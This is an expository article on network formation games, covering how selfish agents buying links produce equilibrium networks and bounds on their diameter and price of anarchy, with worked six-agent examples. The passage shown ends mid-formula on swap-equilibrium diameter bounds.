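# Network formation by rational agents: diameter, clustering and degrees of equilibrium networks

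## What makes a network stable when its members choose their own links?

Network formation games are mathematical models of networks whose members choose their own links. Each member, or agent, is both a player in the game and a node of the network. An agent may stand for a person choosing friends, a firm choosing partners, or an operator choosing which other computer networks to connect with. Links take resources but bring an agent closer to the others, so each agent weighs these two effects. Economists and computer scientists have studied these games since the 1990s. They look at networks that no agent wants to change any further, and ask how far apart the members are, whether friends of friends are friends, and how unevenly the links are spread. Large real networks show regularities in all three properties, and researchers hope that self-interest explains some of them.

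### Distances, triangles and degrees

In an example network of six agents, A to F, the agents A, B and C are all linked to one another, C is linked to D, and D is linked to E and F. The distance between two agents is the number of links on a shortest path between them, so A is 1 away from B and 3 away from E, by way of C and D. The diameter is the largest distance between any two agents, which here is 3.

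An agent's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. A's only neighbours, B and C, are linked, so A's coefficient is 1. B's is also 1, because its only neighbours, A and C, are linked. C has three neighbours, which form three pairs, and only A and B are linked, so its coefficient is 1/3. D's is 0 because none of its neighbours are linked to each other. E and F have only one neighbour each, so their coefficients are 0 by the usual convention. The average over the six agents is 7/18, or about 0.39. An agent's degree is its number of links, and the degree distribution records how many agents have each degree. In this network, two agents have one link, two have two and two have three.

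In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz called networks that combine high clustering with short distances "small-world networks". One of their examples was a network of some 225,000 film actors, in which two actors are linked if they have appeared in the same film. The average distance is only 3.65, and the clustering coefficient is 0.79, against 0.00027 in a random network of similar size and density. They explained this combination with a random procedure. It starts with a ring in which every node is linked to its nearest neighbours, which has many triangles but very long distances. One end of each link is then moved, with some small probability, to a node chosen at random. A few of these shortcuts sharply reduce distances while leaving most of the triangles in place.

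Many later authors use "small world" to mean only that distances are short, and the term has that meaning below unless clustering is also mentioned. In *Selfish Creation of Social Networks*, Bilò, Friedrich and colleagues (2020) require the diameter and average distance to grow at most logarithmically with the number of agents, and list clustering as a separate property. (The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20.) Their third property of real networks is a power-law degree distribution, in which many agents have few links and a few have very many. The share of agents with k links falls roughly as k raised to a fixed negative power, typically between −2 and −3. With an exponent of −2, the share of agents with 2k links is about a quarter of the share with k links.

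Rewiring does little to produce the few nodes with many links. The best-known explanation for them is preferential attachment, another random procedure. New nodes join one at a time and tend to link to nodes that already have many links, so nodes that get ahead early tend to move further ahead.

Both procedures successfully reproduce statistics of real networks from very simple rules, but their nodes have no goals. Links appear through random draws, so neither procedure can predict what would happen if links became more expensive. Bilò and colleagues argue that people and firms choose their connections with care, and that a model with more explanatory power should therefore contain agents who use and change the network to their own advantage. Modeling network formation as a game makes it possible to explain why each link is present or absent, but it requires a strong assumption about how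 well agents understand their position.

### What a link costs and what it saves

The standard game comes from Fabrikant, Luthra and colleagues (2003), in *On a network creation game*. Every agent picks the agents to whom it wants links. It pays a fixed link price, α, for each of them and needs nobody's permission. Once a link exists, everyone may use it in both directions, whoever paid. Agent i then bears this cost, and wants it as low as possible:

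cost of i = α × (number of links i buys) + (sum of i's distances to all other agents)

If no path leads from i to some other agent, the distance between them is infinite, and so is i's cost. In *On Nash Equilibria for a Network Creation Game*, Albers, Eilts and colleagues interpret the first term as what a peer in a computer network pays for hardware and the second as the time it waits for data to travel.

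The link price, α, is measured in units of distance. At α = 3, a new link is worth buying if it shortens the buyer's distances by more than 3 in total. Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games* that dividing the total cost by the number of agents, n, turns the sum of distances into an average. So when α is close to n, one link costs about as much as one extra step of average distance.

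This is the sum game. In the max game, an agent pays α per link plus its distance to the farthest agent, which suits settings where the worst delay matters more than the typical one. Both games, as described here, are unilateral because one agent can create a link alone and pays its full cost.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent can lower its cost by changing its own choices while everyone else's stay the same. An agent may drop two links and buy three others at once, so in an equilibrium no possible set of purchases can leave an agent better off. Each agent has 32 possible sets in a network of six agents, and more than 500 million in a network of thirty. Real people do not compare that many options, and some later work uses a weaker condition called swap equilibrium, in which no agent gains by replacing one of its links with another.

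The six-agent network above is not an equilibrium of the sum game at α = 3. Either A or B pays for the link between them. The payer would save 3 by dropping it and would lengthen only one distance, from 1 to 2.

### The star and the complete network

Now suppose one of the six agents, the centre, buys a link to each of the other five, the leaves. At α = 3 the centre pays 15 for its links and has five distances of 1, so its cost is 20. Each leaf buys no links and is 1 away from the centre and 2 away from each of the other four leaves, so its cost is 9. The six costs add up to 65, of which 15 is for links and 50 for distances.

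No agent gains by changing this. If the centre drops a link, it loses its only path to that leaf and its cost becomes infinite. A leaf that buys a link to another leaf shortens one distance from 2 to 1, so it saves 1 and pays 3, and buying several such links only multiplies the loss. Nothing in this argument depends on the price being 3 or on there being six agents. As Graham, Hamilton and colleagues (2016), in *Anarchy Is Free in Network Creation*, observe, the star with a paying centre is an equilibrium for every α of at least 1. Lecture slides from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, extend this to any star, whoever pays for the links. (In the max game the six-agent star is stable at even lower prices. A leaf can reduce its largest distance from 2 to 1 only by buying links to all four other leaves, which is not worth doing unless α is below 1/4.)

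In the sum game, the complete network, in which every pair has a link, is the only equilibrium when α is below 1. Two agents without a link are at least 2 apart, so either of them can gain by buying the link, which costs less than 1 and shortens the distance by at least 1. The complete network is stable because dropping a link saves less than the 1 it adds to the distance. At exactly α = 1, the star and the complete network are both equilibria.

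Would a planner choose the same networks? The social optimum is the network with the lowest total cost, and a short calculation finds it. Suppose the network has m links. Each link puts two agents at distance 1, and all other pairs are at least 2 apart. Counting every pair from both ends, the distances sum to at least 2n(n − 1) − 2m, so the total cost is at least

(α − 2)m + 2n(n − 1).

If α is above 2, having fewer links lowers this bound. A connected network needs at least n − 1 links, and the star has exactly that many. No two agents in the star are more than 2 links apart, so it meets the bound and is optimal. For six agents at α = 3, the formula gives 5 + 60 = 65, as before. The complete network is optimal when α is below 2, because each added link then lowers the bound.

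When α is between 1 and 2, therefore, the star is stable, but the complete network has a lower total cost. A link between two leaves saves each of them 1. The buyer counts only its own saving, so it won't pay more than 1 for the link, although the link is worth 2 to the pair. The price of anarchy measures this inefficiency as the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Graham and colleagues report that in this range it is about 4/(2 + α) when there are many agents, falling from 4/3 when α is just above 1 to 1 as α approaches 2.

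When α is above 2, the star is both stable and optimal, but worse networks can be stable too. Removing the link between A and B from the first network gives a double star with hubs C and D, in which C pays for the links to A, B and D, and D pays for those to E and F. At α = 3, A's best purchase is a link to D, which brings D, E and F one step closer each. This saves 3 and costs 3, so A gains nothing, and the same is true of the other leaves. The hubs cannot drop a link without cutting someone off, and an extra link would save a hub only 1. The double star is therefore a Nash equilibrium, with a total cost of 73.

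| Six agents, sum game, α = 3 | Links | Sum of distances | Total cost | Diameter | Clustering | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 5 | 50 | 65 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| Double star | 5 | 58 | 73 | 3 | 0 | yes, if the hubs pay |
| First network (A–B link kept) | 6 | 56 | 74 | 3 | 0.39 | no |
| Complete network | 15 | 30 | 75 | 1 | 1 | no |

The price of anarchy for six agents at α = 3 is thus at least 73/65, or about 1.12. The double star is the smallest case of a family that Graham and colleagues analyse, in which k hubs are all linked to one another and each hub also pays for links to α − 1 leaves. At α = 3, the total cost approaches 1.25 times that of the star as k grows.

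Whether the double star is stable depends on who pays for each link. If A had bought its own link to C, it would move that link to D and cut its sum of distances from 11 to 10, so the double star would not be an equilibrium. Albers and colleagues call an equilibrium weak if some agent could change its choices without becoming worse off, and strong if every change would make the agent worse off. With the hubs paying, the double star is weak at α = 3, because A is indifferent to buying the extra link, and strong at any higher price.

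### When both ends must agree

Letting one agent buy a link alone is a reasonable model of one web page linking to another, but an odd model of friendship. *The price of selfish behavior in bilateral network formation* (Corbo and Parkes, 2005) studies the bilateral game, in which a link exists only if both agents want it, and each pays α.

Nash equilibrium is of little use here. If no agent proposes any links, no agent can create one by changing its own choices, so the empty network counts as an equilibrium even though everyone's cost is infinite. Corbo and Parkes instead used pairwise stability, a concept from Jackson and Wolinsky's *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (1996). A network is pairwise stable if no agent gains by dropping one link and no two unlinked agents could add a link that benefits one of them without hurting the other. Jackson and Wolinsky describe the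 concept as relatively weak. It covers only changes to one link at a time and doesn't describe how the network formed.

The need for consent can keep a poor network in place. If the link price in the double star drops to 2.5, A buys the link to D in the unilateral game because it saves 3, and the double star is no longer an equilibrium. In the bilateral game, D must also agree and pay 2.5. D refuses because the link brings only A closer and so saves D only 1. No other missing link would benefit both of its endpoints either, and the double star is pairwise stable.

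In Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model, agents gain from being close to others, whereas in the later game of Fabrikant and colleagues they incur costs for distance. An agent in the connections model receives δ from each direct neighbour, δ² from each agent two steps away, δ³ from each agent three steps away and so on, where δ lies between 0 and 1, and it pays c for each of its own links. Take δ = 0.5 and six agents. If c is below 0.25, the complete network is optimal and is the only pairwise stable one. For c between 0.25 and 1 the star is optimal, but it is stable only up to 0.5. Above 0.5, a link to a leaf costs the centre more than the 0.5 it brings, so the centre drops it. In this upper range, every agent that has links in a stable network has at least two. In the game of Fabrikant and colleagues, the centre keeps every leaf however high α is, because losing contact with anyone has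 infinite cost. The classical results on distances depend on this strong assumption about how much agents value being connected to everybody.

The field has a second root in Bala and Goyal (2000), *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*. The agent who starts a link pays for it alone, as in the model Fabrikant and colleagues published three years later, but agents seek access to what others have, and distance reduces the value of that access only in some versions of the model. The resulting networks have simple shapes, such as the star, or the wheel, in which each agent buys one link and the links form a ring. Bala and Goyal also study how agents adjust their links over time and find that they often reach an equilibrium quickly. Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich (2025), in *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack*, still divide the literature by what agents seek,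 which is reachability in work that follows Bala and Goyal, and centrality, meaning closeness to the others, in work that follows Jackson and Wolinsky or Fabrikant and colleagues. If agents care only about reachability, they have no reason to shorten a long path, so the results on small diameters come from the work on centrality.

### Some equilibria or every equilibrium

At α = 3, six agents can form either a star of diameter 2 or a double star of diameter 3 in equilibrium, and the definition of equilibrium does not select between them. A theorem about these games may therefore show that some equilibrium has a property or that every equilibrium does. The star result for α of at least 1 is of the first kind, so agents could also end up in a different network. Jackson and Wolinsky likewise note that their star is stable at middling costs but "not necessarily the unique pairwise stable graph".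 With four agents, it is never the only stable network in that cost range, because a line or a ring is also stable. Albers and colleagues show that when α is below n/2, the star is the only tree (a connected network without cycles) that can be an equilibrium of the sum game, but they also construct equilibria that are not trees.

A theorem about every equilibrium is harder to prove than one about only some equilibria, but it predicts much more. Graham and colleagues prove that for any non-integer link price α above 2, no Nash equilibrium of the sum game has a diameter above 4 once the number of agents n exceeds α³. Anyone who believes that the agents have reached an equilibrium can use this bound without knowing how they reached it. An upper bound on the price of anarchy also applies to every equilibrium, since it covers the worst one. If only some equilibria have a property, predicting it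 requires a further argument about which equilibrium the agents will reach.

Bilò and colleagues study a social network creation game, a bilateral game in which a link costs more the farther apart its ends would be without it. They bound the diameter of every connected pairwise stable network, but their evidence for high clustering and power-law degrees comes from simulations and covers only the equilibria those simulations reached.

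## Why are distances short when one agent can buy a link alone?

In the unilateral sum game, an agent that is far from a large group of others can buy one link into the middle of the group. This brings every member closer, and nobody can refuse the link. In a Nash equilibrium no agent gains by doing this, so no agent can be very far from a large group. Demaine and colleagues used this observation to derive upper bounds on distance in every equilibrium, which they first presented in 2007. The bounds are strong when the link price α is small and become much weaker as α approaches the number of agents, n.

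### The earlier bounds

A single long path is enough to give an agent a reason to buy a link. Suppose two agents are d steps apart and one buys a link to the other. Its distance to the other end falls from d to 1, which saves d − 1. The next agent along the path was d − 1 away and is now 2 away, which saves d − 3, and the savings keep shrinking by 2 until the middle of the path. They total about d²/4. In an equilibrium this total cannot exceed the link price α, or the agent would buy the link, so d is at most about 2√α. At a link price of 900, no two agents are more than 60 steps apart, however many agents there are.

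In 2003, Fabrikant and colleagues proved a bound of the same order on the price of anarchy. For α between 2 and n², the price of anarchy is O(√α), meaning at most a fixed multiple of √α. This still allows very bad equilibria when α is large. With a million agents and α also a million, the bound is a fixed multiple of 1,000. But a path is only a small part of a network, and a new link usually also brings many agents off the path closer.

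Albers and colleagues took some of these other agents into account and proved that the price of anarchy is at most

15 × (1 + (the smaller of α²/n and n²/α)^(1/3)).

When α is at most √n, α²/n is at most 1, so the bound is at most 30. As α increases further, the bound rises to a peak of 15 × (1 + n^(1/3)) at α = n, then falls. For a million agents, the peak is 1,515. They also proved that the price of anarchy is at most 1.5 once α reaches about 12n log₂ n. For α between √n and n log₂ n, nobody had a constant bound, meaning one that does not depend on n or α.

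### Short distances keep the total cost low

The price of anarchy is a ratio of total costs, but the proofs of Demaine and colleagues are about distances. A shortest-path tree relates the two. The tree can have any agent as its root, and it consists of one shortest path from the root to each other agent. Its depth is the distance from the root to the farthest agent.

Any other agent could keep the tree links that it pays for, drop its other purchases and buy a link to the root. It could then reach everyone by going to the root and following the tree, which takes at most one step more than the root itself needs. In an equilibrium this plan is no improvement, so the agent's current cost is at most

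α × (tree links it pays for + 1) + (sum of the root's distances) + (n − 1).

The root does not need the extra link. Since the tree has n − 1 links in all, adding up the costs of all the agents gives an inequality that Albers and colleagues proved:

total cost ≤ 2α(n − 1) + n × (sum of the root's distances) + (n − 1)².

In a tree of depth d, the root's distances sum to at most (n − 1)d, so the equilibrium's total cost is less than 2α(n − 1) + (d + 1)n(n − 1). The star, which is optimal when α is at least 2, costs at least α(n − 1) + n(n − 1). The link term in the equilibrium's bound is twice the star's and the distance term is d + 1 times the star's, so Demaine and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium costs at most d + 1 times as much as the star. The price of anarchy is therefore at most d + 1 if every equilibrium has an agent within d steps of everybody.

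This estimate is loose. In the double star of six agents, a hub is within 2 steps of everyone, so the estimate caps the ratio at 3, but the true ratio at α = 3 is about 1.12. For α up to n, however, the ratio is also at least a third of the average distance, because the star costs less than 3n(n − 1) and an equilibrium with an average distance of D costs at least D/3 times as much. A constant price of anarchy therefore implies a constant average distance in this range. When α is far above n, links make up most of the total cost, so long distances affect the ratio less. Albers and colleagues show that the agents' total spending on links in an equilibrium is at most twice the optimal total cost, so excessive spending on links cannot by itself make the ratio large.

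### Cheap links and a diameter of at most 5

Demaine and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium with α of at least 1, more than n/(2α) agents lie within two steps of each agent u, counting u itself.

If fewer than half of all agents are more than two steps from u, more than half are within two steps and the claim holds. Otherwise, at least half are farther away, and each of them has a shortest path to u through an agent exactly two steps from u, which we call its gateway. Each gateway also counts as its own gateway. If u bought a link to a gateway, every agent using it would be one step closer to u. Since u has not bought the link, at most α agents use any one gateway. More than n/2 agents have a gateway, so there must be more than n/(2α) gateways.

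Suppose some agent v is six or more steps from u. Everyone within two steps of u is then at least 4 steps from v. If v bought a link to u, it could reach each of them in at most 3 steps, saving at least 1 per agent. At n = 1,000,000 and α = 700, this group has more than 1,000,000/1,400 members, which means at least 715. The link would save v at least 715 and cost 700, so v would buy it. No such v can therefore exist in an equilibrium, and no two agents are more than 5 steps apart.

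The same argument works whenever n/(2α) is at least α. Demaine and colleagues state that for α below √(n/2), which is about 707 for a million agents, the diameter is at most 5 and the price of anarchy at most 6. The proof of the diameter bound uses only the assumption that no agent gains by buying one more link, so the bound holds regardless of who paid for the existing links or how the network formed.

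At even lower prices, some agent must have many links. If no agent has more than Δ links, at most 1 + Δ² agents can lie within two steps of anyone. When α is below the cube root of n/2, or about 79 for a million agents, there must be more than α² agents within two steps, so Δ must exceed α − 1. An agent four steps from the one with Δ links could buy a link to it and come at least one step closer to it and to all its neighbours, saving at least Δ + 1, which is more than α. So everyone is within 3 steps of the best-connected agent, and the price of anarchy is at most 4. Graham and colleagues prove that for any fixed non-integer α above 2, the price of anarchy tends to 1 as the number of agents grows. For a fixed integer α of at least 2, it stays above 1 by at least a fixed amount.

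### How a neighbourhood grows

Once α passes 707, the proof no longer works for a million agents. At α = 900 it guarantees only 556 agents within two steps, and moving one step closer to 556 agents saves less than the 900 a link costs. Demaine and colleagues therefore use these small groups to show that larger ones exist farther out. They compare the technique to region growing, a method from approximation algorithms.

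Suppose n = 1,000,000 and α = 900, and let u be an agent with at most half of all agents within 7 steps. Let S be the set of agents exactly 7 steps from u. We choose centres from S greedily. The first centre can be any agent in S, and we mark every agent in S within 4 steps of it. We then choose an unmarked agent in S as the next centre, mark the agents in S within 4 steps of that one, and repeat until all of S is marked.

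There must be many centres. At least 500,000 agents are more than 7 steps from u, and a shortest path from each of them to u passes through an agent exactly 7 steps from u. We assign each far agent to the centre that marked the agent at distance 7 on its path. If u bought a link to a centre, it could reach any agent marked by that centre in at most 1 + 4 = 5 steps instead of 7, saving at least 2 steps for each far agent assigned to the centre. Since u has not bought such a link, each centre has at most 450 far agents, so there must be at least 1,112 centres.

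Any two centres are more than 4 steps apart, so no agent can be within 2 steps of both, and the groups around the centres do not overlap. Each centre has at least 556 agents within 2 steps, and all these agents are within 7 + 2 = 9 steps of u. Together they number more than 617,000, which is well over half the network.

The general lemma replaces 2 with any radius k. If every agent has more than Y agents within k steps, then one of two things is true:

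- some agent has more than half of all agents within 2k + 3 steps; or
- every agent has more than Y × n/α agents within 3k + 3 steps.

The radius roughly triples at each application, while the guaranteed number of agents grows by a factor of n/α.

If α is below n/2 and more than half of the agents in an equilibrium network are within k steps of an agent u, then everyone is within 2k + 1 steps of u. Suppose instead that some agent v is at least 2k + 2 steps from u. Everyone within k steps of u is then at least k + 2 steps from v, and a link from v to u would reduce this to at most k + 1. The link would shorten v's total distance to the others by more than n/2, which is more than α, so v would buy it and the network would not be in equilibrium.

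### From 5 steps to 43

Repeated use of the lemma gives the radii 2, 9, 30, 93 and so on, each three times the one before plus 3. If α is below n^(1−ε) for some positive ε, the factor n/α is more than n^ε. After about 1/ε applications the guaranteed number of agents would exceed n, which is impossible, so before then some agent must have more than half of the network nearby. Demaine and colleagues write a₁ = 2, a₂ = 9 and so on for the radii, and show that everyone is within 4a + 7 steps of some agent, where a is the radius with the number 1/ε rounded up. The resulting bound on the price of anarchy is

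4.667 × 3^(1/ε, rounded up) + 8.

The number of agents does not appear in this formula, so for any fixed ε the bound is constant. The diameter is therefore also bounded by a constant, since any two agents can reach each other through the agent that is close to everyone.

At n = 1,000,000 and α = 900, 1/ε rounds up to 2, so by the theorem some agent is within 4 × 9 + 7 = 43 steps of everyone. At α = 700 the diameter is at most 5. These upper bounds don't show whether networks actually become much wider when the price rises from 700 to 900.

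The jump in the bound comes from the method of proof. The theorem covers a whole range of link prices with one formula, so its bound is loose in any particular case. In the example above, either some agent has more than half of the network within 7 steps, in which case everyone is within 15 steps of it, or every agent has more than half within 9 steps, in which case everyone is within 19 steps of every agent. Applying the lemma directly therefore lowers the bound from 43 to 19. Counting the savings more carefully in the simpler proof for α = 700 lowers it further. An agent v that is 7 steps from u would save at least 2 steps to each of the 556 agents around u by buying a link to u. The total saving of at least 1,112 exceeds the link price of 900, so the diameter at α = 900 is at most 6.

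The careful count shows that the diameter is below 5 + 2α²/n. This bound is strong when α is near √n but weakens quickly as α grows. At α = 9,000 it allows a diameter of 166, while the argument from a single path allows 189. The growth lemma, used directly, does better at this price. It shows that some agent is within 61 steps of everyone, so the diameter is at most 122. The theorem's own formula gives a slightly weaker bound of 127.

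The constant can also be very large. With ε = 0.1, the bound on the price of anarchy is about 275,600. The theorem covers a million agents facing a link price of 250,000, but the single-path argument already limits the diameter of their network to 1,000. The theorem is informative about what happens as n grows very large while α stays below the same power of n. For a network of a given size, an older or cruder bound may be better.

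### When a link costs about n

When the link price α equals n, the factor n/α is 1, so the growth lemma gives no growth. Demaine and colleagues needed another idea for this case.

The lemma above uses a saving of only 2 steps for each far agent. Demaine and colleagues place the centres farther out, at distance 4k + 1 from u, while still marking everyone within 2k steps of a centre. A link from u to a centre then brings each agent assigned to it closer by at least (4k + 1) − (2k + 1) = 2k steps. In equilibrium, this link can't save u more than its price α, so each centre has at most α/(2k) assigned agents. Unless some agent has more than half of the network within 4k + 1 steps, there must therefore be at least kn/α centres. Each centre again has its own separate group within k steps, so the guaranteed number of agents grows by a factor of kn/α as the radius increases from k to 5k + 1.

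The growth now speeds up because the factor increases with the radius k. At α = n, a radius of 100 gives a factor of 100, and the next radius, 501, gives a factor of 501. The factor exceeds 1 only when the radius is above α/n, so the process must start from a radius above that value. For prices below 12n log₂ n, Demaine and colleagues start at a radius of 12 log₂ n. They need no theorem for this first neighbourhood, because any connected network that extends k steps from an agent has more than k agents within k steps of that agent.

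After j rounds the radius is about 5^j times its starting value, and the guaranteed number of agents is at least

5^(0 + 1 + 2 + ... + (j − 1)) = 5^(j(j − 1)/2).

This number cannot exceed n, so j is less than 1 + √(log₂ n). The radius at that point is at most a fixed multiple of 5^√(log₂ n) × log₂ n, and so is the price of anarchy. For link prices above 12n log₂ n, Albers and colleagues had already found a constant bound on the price of anarchy. The price of anarchy is therefore 2^O(√log n) for every link price, where the O allows any fixed multiple of √log n in the exponent.

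This bound eventually falls below every power of n, however small, because its exponent grows only as √(log₂ n). A power such as n^0.01 is 2 raised to a fixed multiple of log₂ n, and √(log₂ n) becomes negligible compared with log₂ n as n increases. No earlier bound for this range fell below every power of n, and the one from Albers and colleagues was n^(1/3) at α = n. But the new bound still grows faster than log₂ n, and even faster than (log₂ n)¹⁰, so the theorem does not show that equilibria are small worlds, which would require logarithmic distances.

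For a million agents, 5^√(log₂ n) is about 1,300, while log₂ n is about 20. With the constant factors from the proof, the full bound exceeds a million, so it rules out nothing at this size. Even without these factors and the extra log₂ n, the expression falls below n^(1/3) only when there are more than about 400 trillion agents. The result is important as a statement about growth, but it is of no practical use for any social network.

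*The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games* (2009) studies a game in which several agents can share the price of one link. For α up to a fixed multiple of n, the game's equilibria have diameter at most a fixed multiple of (log₂ n)^2.32. Agents who can share the price will build a link if it saves them more than α in total, and a link between two large groups helps the members of both. As a result, when α is near n, the guaranteed size of a neighbourhood is roughly squared at each round, so only about log₂ log₂ n rounds are needed, compared with √(log₂ n) in the unilateral game, where the buyer considers only its own savings.

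| Agents (n) | log₂ n | Cooperative game: (log₂ n)^2.32 | Unilateral game: 5^√(log₂ n) | Albers and colleagues at α = n: n^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 20 | 1,040 | 1,320 | 100 |
| 10¹² | 40 | 5,200 | 25,900 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 60 | 13,300 | 254,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 26,000 | 1,740,000 | 100,000,000 |

The table leaves out all constant factors, and the extra log₂ n in the unilateral bound, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful.

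### The conjecture of a constant price of anarchy

Demaine and colleagues conjecture that the price of anarchy in the unilateral sum game is constant for all link prices. According to *An Improved Bound for the Tree Conjecture in Network Creation Games* (2021), Fabrikant and colleagues had already conjectured this in 2003, when they showed that equilibria without cycles cost at most five times the optimum. If the conjecture is true, the bounds increase near α = n only because of limits in the proofs.

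Later work has narrowed the range in which the conjecture could fail. In *On the Constant Price of Anarchy Conjecture*, Àlvarez and Messegué (2018) proved a constant bound on the price of anarchy for α above n(1 + ε), for any fixed positive ε, by showing that every equilibrium in this range either is a tree or has a diameter below some constant. The earlier theorem covers α below n^(1−ε), so the conjecture remains open only for prices close to n, including fixed fractions of n such as n/2 or n/10, where the best known upper bound is still 2^O(√log n).

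An equilibrium with long distances in this remaining range would be very strange. If the distances from two agents v and w to a third agent differ by i steps, a link between v and w would bring the more distant of the two i − 1 steps closer to the third agent. Neither v nor w has bought this link, so these savings add up to at most 2α over all third agents. The distances from v and w to another agent therefore differ on average by at most 1 + 2α/n, which is 3 when α = n, even if v and w are very far apart.

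Àlvarez and Messegué (2020), in *New Insights into the Structure of Equilibria for the Network Creation Game*, use this kind of argument to show that the whole network has one typical distance. At α = n, each agent's distance to at least 90% of all agents is within 41 steps of that typical distance. If the typical distance were 10,000, every agent would be between 9,959 and 10,041 steps from at least 90% of the network. Nobody has proved that such an equilibrium is impossible, although social networks look nothing like this.

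The conjecture was still open in September 2026. *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game is not constant* (Schlegel, 2026) settles the corresponding question for the max game, with equilibria whose cost relative to the optimum grows without limit. These networks are not a counterexample for the sum game. They are stable at a link price of 1 because adding a few links always leaves some agent far away, so the buyer's largest distance never falls by more than the links cost. In the sum game, the buyer would also count its shorter distances to all the other agents.

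## Is the diameter at most logarithmic in the number of agents?

In a small world of n agents, distances are around log n or a modest multiple of it. For a million agents, the base-2 logarithm is about 20. In the unilateral sum game, large equilibrium networks are small worlds unless the link price α is close to n. When α is close to n, the best known upper bound on distances grows faster than any power of log n. In *Basic Network Creation Games*, Alon, Demaine and colleagues (2010) approached the problem through a simpler game without a link price. They conjectured that distances in its equilibria are polylogarithmic, meaning at most some fixed power of log n. A later counterexample ruled out the way they hoped to prove this, and a related construction has since shown that equilibria of the max game are not always small worlds.

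### Comparing one link with another

An agent in the classical game chooses among all possible sets of links. Wang (2021) notes in *On Tree Equilibria in Max-Distance Network Creation Games* that finding the best set is NP-hard in both the sum game and the max game, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Agents with limited computing power therefore cannot tell in general whether their network is a Nash equilibrium. Nikoletseas, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2013) add in *On the Structure of Equilibria in Basic Network Formation* that such agents cannot be expected to reach one through selfish improvements either.

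Alon and colleagues instead use swap equilibrium, which requires only that no agent gains by replacing one of its links with another. Among thirty agents, an agent with three links has 3 × 26 = 78 possible swaps, compared with more than 500 million sets of links it could buy. A swap leaves the number of links unchanged, so the link price doesn't affect the choice and only distances matter. An agent wants to reduce the sum of its distances to the others in the sum version, and its largest distance in the max version. For the max version, Alon and colleagues also require that deleting any link would increase the largest distance of both its ends.

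Swap equilibrium is easier to satisfy than Nash equilibrium because agents consider only single swaps, but harder because either end of a link may move it, whoever paid for it. The 2010 paper did not account for this second difference when it stated that its upper bounds apply automatically to the classical game at every link price. The 2013 journal version, by Alon and colleagues, describes the two games only as closely related. *Distance-Uniform Graphs with Large Diameter* (Lavrov, Loh and Messegué, 2017) warns that transferring results between the games requires care, since only a link's buyer can swap it in the classical game.

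A bound on the diameter of swap equilibria does not cover every Nash equilibrium of the sum game. For example, the double star of six agents is a Nash equilibrium at α = 3 if the hubs pay for all the links, because the leaves then cannot move them. In the swap game, the leaves can move their links and gain by doing so, which means the double star is not a sum swap equilibrium.

### In the sum version, the only stable tree is the star

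Suppose a tree in sum swap equilibrium has a diameter of 3 or more. It then contains a path of four agents, v, a, b and w. Cutting the three links between them splits the tree into four parts, each containing one of the four. Let s_v, s_a, s_b and s_w be the number of agents in each part.

If v replaces its link to a with a link to b, it gets one step closer to every agent in the parts around b and w, and one step farther from every agent in the part around a. Since v does not gain from this change, s_b + s_w ≤ s_a. Likewise, w does not gain by replacing its link to b with a link to a, so s_v + s_a ≤ s_b. Adding the two inequalities gives s_v + s_w ≤ 0, which is impossible because each part contains at least one agent. The diameter is therefore at most 2, and a tree of diameter 2 is a star.

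In the max version, a stable tree can have a diameter of 3. The double star is an example, because a leaf that moves its link to the other hub is still 3 steps from the leaves it left behind. Trees with a larger diameter are unstable, because the largest distances of any two agents in a max swap equilibrium differ by at most 1. If agent w's largest distance exceeded agent v's by 2 or more, w could reduce it by replacing the first link on its shortest path to v with a direct link to v. Everyone would then be at most one step farther from w than from v. In a tree of diameter 4, the middle agent has a largest distance of 2 and the agents at the ends have 4, so an end agent would swap.

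### An example of diameter 3 and its correction

Networks with cycles are harder to analyse. Until 2010, all known sum swap equilibria had a diameter of 2, and Alon and colleagues set out to show that 3 is possible. Their first example, with thirteen agents, was wrong. *Correction* reports that one agent can reduce its sum of distances from 27 to 26 by swapping one link for another, because its new neighbour is linked to its old one. The original proof missed that link between the neighbours.

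Their replacement has eight agents and ten links. Agents 1 to 8 form a line, with three further links, 1–5, 4–8 and 2–7. Agents 2, 4, 5 and 7 have three links each and reach everyone within 2 steps. No swap can help them, because they would still have three links and the other four agents can't be closer than distance 2. Agents 1, 3, 6 and 8 have two links each and a sum of distances of 13. The lowest possible sum with two links is 2 + 5 × 2 = 12. To reach it, agent 1 would need links to agents 4 and 7, the only pair whose neighbours include everyone else. It is currently linked to 2 and 5, so it would have to move both links, and a swap moves only one. Agent 3 would also have to move both its links, and the same is true of agents 6 and 8, which are mirror images of 3 and 1.

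A computer search found no example of diameter 3 with fewer than eight agents. In the 2013 version, Alon and colleagues still listed as an open question whether any sum swap equilibrium has a diameter above 3.

### The upper bound without a link price

Alon and colleagues proved that every sum swap equilibrium has a diameter of at most 2^O(√log n), which is far above 3 and has the same form as the bound for the unilateral sum game. The proof for the unilateral game relied on agents refusing to buy links that save less than α, so the proof for swap equilibria needed another limit on what a link can save.

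That limit comes from links whose deletion would increase their owners' distances only slightly. Unless the diameter is at most 2 log₂ n, every agent u has some agent x within log₂ n steps that could delete one of its links without increasing its sum of distances by more than 2n(1 + log₂ n). The increase is limited because the link lies on a short cycle, so x could use the rest of the cycle instead. Without such a cycle, the network around u would form a tree. By an argument like the one for stars, the branches of that tree would at least double in size with each step towards u, and they would soon contain more than n agents.

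Now suppose that a new link from u to some agent v would reduce u's total distance to the other agents by more than 5n log₂ n. A link to v would reduce the nearby agent x's total distance by almost as much, since its distances differ from u's by at most log₂ n each. Agent x could therefore gain by redirecting its spare link to v. So in an equilibrium, no new link reduces any agent's total distance by more than 5n log₂ n. With this quantity in place of the link price, the growth of neighbourhoods gives the bound as before.

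Nikoletseas and colleagues later found a tighter limit. For two agents with more than one link each, their distances to a randomly chosen third agent differ by at most 3 on average. From this they derived that the diameter is at most

6n/s + 2 + 4k,

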